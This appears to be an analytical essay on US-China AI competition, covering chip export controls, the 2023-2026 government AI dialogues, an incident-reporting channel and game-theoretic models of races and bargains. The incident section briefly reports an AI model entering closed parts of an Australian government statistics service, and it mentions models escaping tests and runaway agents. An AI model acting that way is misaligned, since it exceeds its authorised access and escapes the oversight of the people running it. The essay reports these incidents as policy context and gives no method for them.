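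Both models assume that a government applies pressure because of what it thinks of its rival. Domestic politics seems to have mattered at least as much in the 2026 US chip restrictions. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says the Commerce Department was scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Trump also has a habit of threatening Beijing before meetings. The administration was divided over overseas chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Chinese officials could not be sure how much each motive mattered. If they took the restrictions for a deliberate message from a united government, an argument inside Washington could have started another round of retaliation.

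### China's self-reliance policy before 2022

Even where the spiral model predicted what China did, American pressure may not have caused it, and some of what looks like a response to the controls would have happened anyway. The national chip fund was already eight years old when the controls began, and the "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 set a target for domestic suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials by 2025.

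The size of China's chip fund gives a rough idea of how much difference the controls of 2022 and 2023 made. China raised about 139 billion yuan for the fund in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in May 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first. The same growth rate would have made the third about 300 billion yuan, so the actual figure was some 15% above the trend. On this measure, the controls made only a modest difference.

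Two earlier rounds are a very short trend, though, and American pressure had probably already affected the second. In 2018 Washington nearly destroyed the Chinese telecoms company ZTE by cutting off its supply of American parts, and in 2019 it blacklisted Huawei. If the second round was partly a response to these moves, the trend already includes, and so hides, some of the effect of pressure.

Measures of state spending also leave out how incentives changed for private companies. Before 2022 most Chinese AI developers preferred Nvidia's chips, whatever the government wanted, because the chips were better and came with familiar software. Once developers could no longer rely on buying them, they had a reason of their own to work with Huawei. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers that the government had struggled to find for them under its self-reliance policy. But China also came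 to dominate electric cars and solar panels without any comparable American ban, which suggests that its industrial ambitions do not depend much on provocation.

### Weaker but more hostile

Pressure can also weaken a rival while making it more hostile, so both sides of the argument can point to supporting evidence.

There is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI development. Lindsay Gorman, a technology analyst at the German Marshall Fund, defended them in a debate by quoting the head of DeepSeek, who said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (reported by IT Brief New Zealand). *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made Chinese AI development costlier and less certain. It also describes how Chinese companies adapted, with chips that complied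 with the rules, better software and models that needed less computing power.

The effect on China's intentions is much harder to observe. Triolo and others think the chip controls convinced Beijing that Washington wants to hold China down, and China's mineral export controls are consistent with that. But nobody can know what Chinese leaders would have believed without the chip controls.

The danger from a rival can be modeled as its capability multiplied by the probability that it will use that capability aggressively. Suppose China's capability would be 100 without controls and the probability 20%, so the danger is 20. If controls cut capability to 70 but raise the probability to 25%, the danger falls to 17.5.

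| | Capability | Probability of aggressive use | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Controls, at first | 70 | 25% | 17.5 |
| Controls, after China has caught up | 100 | 25% | 25 |

The controls make the United States safer at first, but less safe later if China builds its own chips and the resentment lasts. With these figures, they remain worthwhile only while they hold Chinese capability below 80, though they could still be worthwhile after that if Washington used the time to improve its defences or reach an agreement that lowered the probability again.

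Supporters of controls who believe that superintelligence is only a few years away care mostly about the middle row, because they expect the contest to be over before China catches up. People who expect a long competition should worry more about the last row. The two groups can therefore disagree about chip controls even if they agree about China's aims and its response so far.

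## Whether talks and agreements have calmed the rivalry

The United States and China have talked about AI intermittently since late 2023. The three positions expect different things from an offer to cooperate. In the spiral model, an offer reassures a frightened rival, which responds with one of its own. In the deterrence model, an expansionist rival takes the offer as a sign of weakness, uses the talks to gain time and then asks for more. People who think the value of arriving first drives the race expect goodwill to matter little. They predict agreement only where both governments fear the same loss, or where each can check what the other does. On this view, the two governments might agree to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but not to slow AI development.

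### From San Francisco to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The only round under Biden took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. China-US Focus (2024) reported that the talks produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement.

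Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes the mismatch to the offices in charge. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation through its North America department and treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation and wanted to discuss specific dangers.

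Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue then lapsed. After Trump returned to office, the two governments argued mostly about chips.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Trump told Fox News afterwards that guardrails were possible but hard to agree on while the US and China were competing. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

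On 20 September Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, discussed AI in New York during a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), but it was the first only in the new trade channel. Bessent said he wanted a common understanding of the main dangers, including runaway AI agents and hackers who work for no government (Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). Days later, at their Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

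When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

### Two versions of each agreement

The two governments have not signed a joint text on AI. Each has described the agreements in its own words, and the descriptions differ.

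| Occasion | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2023 | The leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks | AI is one item in a list of subjects for cooperation, next to counter-narcotics |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No formal White House announcement at first; Trump and Bessent mention guardrails in interviews | A government dialogue to promote AI's development as well as improve its governance |
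| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November" |
| Agenda for November 2026 | Testing models before release, keeping human judgement in command, and alerts about incidents | Risks and benefits, with no list of topics |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September statements, which match almost word for word except for the date and the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI, but the Chinese statement kept "AI". The difference may only reflect Trump's preferred wording, but it could cause trouble if someone later claimed that an agreement about superintelligence didn't cover an ordinary model.

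The two governments' differences over the agenda matter more. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent set out the American topics in a speech on 10 November. Of these, China has publicly committed to discussing only incidents. When its foreign ministry mentions the dialogue, it usually adds that it wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, as it did at a September briefing reported by Xinhua. Washington has never endorsed that role for the UN, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen make it less likely to do so. Beijing also objected to "exclusive circles" in AI on 16 November, when a reporter asked about a declaration the United States had signed with nine other countries, according to Yicai (2026).

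The Shenzhen understanding is vague even in Bessent's version. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first statement would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might cover only the order to start a war, which no government has proposed delegating to AI.

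### The November deadline and the incident channel

It is unclear whether the dialogue met its deadline. In October China's foreign ministry would not say when the first meeting would take place, and told a reporter to ask the responsible department (Wallstreetcn, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that the two sides had talked "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later there was still no date. On 24 November Gilad Abiri's Caixin essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due that month.

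Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI. The two presidents did discuss it there, which on a generous reading kept the promise, but no working session between the governments on how to test models is known to have taken place by the end of November.

The incident channel is also still mostly a plan. In mid-November Bessent still described it as something the countries were setting up. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that nobody has said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, had raised much the same doubts in September.

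The threshold for reporting an incident to the other country is hard to set. A month before the Hugging Face break-in in July, an OpenAI model entered closed parts of an Australian government statistics service. Neither incident involved China, and it is unclear whether Washington should have told Beijing about them. If the channel covers only attacks on the other country, it would miss early signs of a shared danger, but if it covers every escape from a test, American officials would regularly tell Beijing what their companies' models can do.

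### What the promises would cost an expansionist state

As costly signals, most of the commitments that the two governments have made or discussed are weak.

| Commitment | Cost to an expansionist state | Could the other side check? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Very little, because ambitious leaders also want to control their own weapons | No |
| Regular AI dialogue | Officials' time, and it may learn something useful | Yes, but attendance shows little |
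| Exchange of testing methods | Little, unless the tests reveal what its own models can do | Partly |
| Incident channel | Embarrassment and lost secrecy, but only when it reports something | Only if it hears of the incident another way |
| Humans in military decisions | Little if one officer can approve a thousand targets at once; a good deal if it rules out weapons that act faster than people can | Hardly |

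None of these promises would stop a state from racing. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. The United States gave up even less by making the nuclear statement than the table suggests, because its 2022 nuclear policy already required a human in the loop. The statement still has some use, since it gives both armed forces a reason to refuse if someone proposes automating a launch, and both countries would lose from an accidental nuclear war. But it provides almost no evidence about whether either country wants superiority.

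Use of the incident channel could be better evidence of a state's intentions than signing up to it, which proves little because an expansionist state can join and stay silent. As an illustration, suppose Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that China is a security seeker. Suppose a security seeker would report a serious accident 70% of the time and an expansionist state 30% of the time. A prompt Chinese report would then raise Washington's estimate to about 61%, while learning of an accident that China had kept quiet about would lower it to about 22%.

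### Whether the talks calmed anything

The better mood of 2026 mostly came before the talks, so it is weak evidence that they calmed the rivalry. The Beijing summit followed the trade truce of October 2025, and the Geneva talks followed a broader effort by Biden and Xi to repair relations. Governments find it easier to schedule meetings when relations have already improved.

The September agreement did not stop either side from competing. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit, and after the summit Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China protested against the chip rules but went ahead with the summit. In August 2022, by contrast, it had cancelled several military talks and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The talks have therefore survived some pressure,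 though Beijing may simply have cared more about tariffs.

The talks and agreements give the spiral model only modest support, because the two governments have matched each other's small steps but neither has followed one with a larger concession. The model's defenders can fairly reply that nobody has tried serious reassurance. Cai, quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China, wants the two governments to exchange incident reports and methods for evaluating models, which would go further than anything they have done.

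Some evidence also supports the deterrence model. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. The model predicts that an expansionist state will read an offer this way. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing used the May summit to buy time and head off new export controls. Yet the larger demands that the model predicts have not appeared. China asked for relief from export controls in Geneva, before it had received any concession, and its published accounts of the 2026 agreements do not attach that or any other condition.

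American officials drew the opposite conclusion from the same talks. Bessent, explaining in May why the two countries would discuss guardrails, said that China was "substantially behind". Each side could therefore enter the talks believing that the other was there because it was losing. That belief makes talks easier to start, since neither government feels humiliated, but makes a bargain harder to reach, since each expects the other to give way.

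The third position fits the record best. The two governments have agreed, or say they might agree, about nuclear launch, runaway AI and models in the hands of terrorists or criminals. Both would lose from any of these. They have agreed on nothing about the pace of development, where one might gain at the other's expense and neither can easily check what the other is doing. This is only weak evidence, though, because diplomats usually begin with easy subjects whatever drives the rivalry.

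### Revealing a close race

Talks between rivals could make matters worse, for example by showing them how close their race is. Some supporters of cooperation overlook this risk and assume that talks can at worst achieve nothing.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gave an early warning. In its model of an AI race, teams can skip safety precautions to move faster, and the danger increases as they know more about each other's capabilities.

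Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reached a more mixed result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, each competitor trades safety for performance, and a disaster would harm everyone. They compare what happens when competitors know nobody's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's. Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. A state that learns it is far ahead can be more careful, and one that learns it is far behind has less reason to take risks. But two states that learn they are nearly even will both sacrifice safety for performance.

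Suppose, for example, that the risk of disaster is 15% when neither side knows the gap, 30% when both know it is small and 5% when both know it is large. If q is the probability that the gap is small, the expected risk after revealing it is 0.30q + 0.05(1 − q), which equals 15% when q is 0.4. Openness therefore lowers the expected risk if the chance of a small gap is below 40%, and raises it if the chance is higher.

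The model also distinguishes races by how decisive they are, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that in very decisive races, full openness is safer than each side knowing only its own strength. The people who most fear a winner-takes-all race to superintelligence may therefore have the most reason to want openness, if they accept the model.

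The best American and Chinese models are only months apart, but American companies have about seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Exchanging test results would draw attention to how close the models are, while exchanging data-centre records would show the wide gap in computing power, so sharing the records might do more to calm the rivalry. However, China would be reluctant to reveal its weakness, and the gap might not discourage it from competing if it expected to catch up.

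The two governments could avoid much of this problem by sharing their testing methods but not their results. For example, American officials could explain how they test whether a model will deceive its users, without disclosing how their newest model scored. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) argues for a narrow technical exchange, and Chan suggests starting with information that reveals nothing sensitive.

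### Helping the state that is behind

Cooperation can also give a rival useful knowledge, and sometimes that is its purpose. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a bargain in which the leading state shares knowledge of a technology and the laggard gives up the race in return. The name comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and medicine while inspecting them for signs of weapons work.

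Suppose winning the race would be worth 20 to the laggard, it has a 20% chance of winning, and racing costs it 2. The expected value of racing is then 20% of 20, minus 2, which is 2. If the leader offers knowledge with peaceful uses worth 3, the laggard does better by accepting and staying out of the race.

It would do even better by accepting the shared knowledge and then racing in secret. Let m be the probability that inspectors catch the cheating in time, in which case it wins nothing from the race. If the shared knowledge does not help it race, cheating adds 4(1 − m) − 2 to what it already has, so the deal holds if m is at least 50%. If the knowledge doubles its chance of winning to 40%, cheating adds 8(1 − m) − 2, and m must be at least 75%.

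A leading country should therefore share the benefits of a technology and withhold its methods, where it can tell them apart. Nuclear history shows how hard that is. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974.

Medicines and translation tools developed with AI would be fairly safe to share, but advanced chips and training methods would not. Safety research falls in between. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army, and a test for dangerous hacking ability can show a developer how to improve that ability. The Carnegie Endowment rejects any deal that trades chips for Chinese safety promises. That seems right on these figures, because chips help the side that is behind to race, and inspectors are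 far from being able to catch three in four cheats.

### False confidence and resentment

An agreement that does not work can be worse than none if people rely on it. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while party to a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspections. A hotline can fail simply because nobody answers it.

Washington has struggled to reach Beijing in past crises. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Later that year, Isaac Kardon of the Carnegie Endowment warned that another accident like the 2001 collision would be nearly impossible to de-escalate. An AI incident might leave less time to respond than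 the collision or the balloon did, and a Chinese official would have to decide whether a warning about a runaway American model was honest or a cover story for an attack.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need to. A channel that officials use every month for small incidents is more likely to work in a large one, because both sides will know who is calling and what a normal message looks like. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, thinks the two governments also need shared criteria for what counts as an incident, since one side could otherwise mistake a technical failure for an attack.

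Failed agreements can also increase bitterness. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a set of Basic Principles promising not to seek unilateral advantage at each other's expense, but they never agreed on what the words meant. Soviet leaders valued the document mainly as recognition that their country was the equal of the United States, and they kept supporting revolutions in Africa. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union had cheated, and détente lost support in the United States.

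The "constructive relationship of strategic stability" that Trump and Xi endorsed in May 2026 carries a similar risk. The phrase was China's, and the White House adopted it in its fact sheet, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Six months later, when Washington restricted Chinese access to foreign data centres, Beijing said this violated the two countries' understanding. American officials evidently thought they had made no such commitment. Without the May agreement, China would still have objected to the rule, but it could not have accused the Americans of bad faith.

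Narrow agreements have a better record. In the same month as the Basic Principles, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent collisions and mock attacks at sea. Officers from both sides met every year to review incidents, even after détente collapsed. The AI channel could work the same way if Washington and Beijing let technical staff run it and kept it out of the trade talks. So far, however, Bessent and He lead both the AI dialogue and the tariff negotiations. Senior officials can get things done quickly, but a quarrel over tariffs could now stop the AI talks too.

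### Cooperation between near-equals

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in 2025 that the United States and China should cooperate as near-equals. American officials who think a lead gives them leverage in negotiations tend to assume instead that Washington should bargain from as far ahead as possible.

The argument for near-equality is strongest where a bargain depends on each side's power to punish the other for breaking it. In one version of the payoff table, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3 and mutual racing 1. If the competition has many rounds, a state that cheats gains 1 point in that round and loses 2 in every later round, because its rival races too. It will keep the bargain if the chance of another round is at least one in three.

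If one state is so far ahead that it still gets 2.5 from mutual racing, it loses only half a point in each later round after it cheats. It will therefore keep the bargain only if the chance of another round is at least two in three. If it gets 3 or more from mutual racing, it has no reason to keep the bargain. The weaker state can work this out too, and will not trust a promise that the stronger one can break without losing anything.

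A sceptic could reply that near-equality is the worst position if cooperation fails. CNAS argues that close rivals lower their standards to keep up, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that a close race is dangerous once both sides know it is close. To create equality, the United States would also have to give up some of its lead by selling chips or sharing research, and it could not take these back if China broke the agreement. Suppose keeping its lead without an agreement is worth 2 to the United States, an equal partnership that lasts is worth 3, and one that collapses is worth 0. Washington should then accept only if it is at least two-thirds sure the partnership will last. The Carnegie Endowment, which was not replying to Goldstein and Salib, considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

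The reply is weaker if the US lead is already small or likely to disappear. American and Chinese models are already nearly equal, so the United States would not need to give anything up to reach near parity. It could offer to match Chinese restraint from their current positions and keep its advantage in chips as insurance against cheating. China might refuse, since that advantage looks like a threat to Beijing.

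Timing is a harder problem for Goldstein and Salib. The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues implies that the threat of retaliation weakens as AGI approaches, so nearly equal rivals would find a bargain easiest to keep while AGI still looks distant. Yet many leaders may not see the need for a bargain until AGI looks close. Nothing the two governments have agreed to since 2023 would justify two-thirds confidence in an equal partnership, because neither has yet had to keep a promise that set it back in the race.
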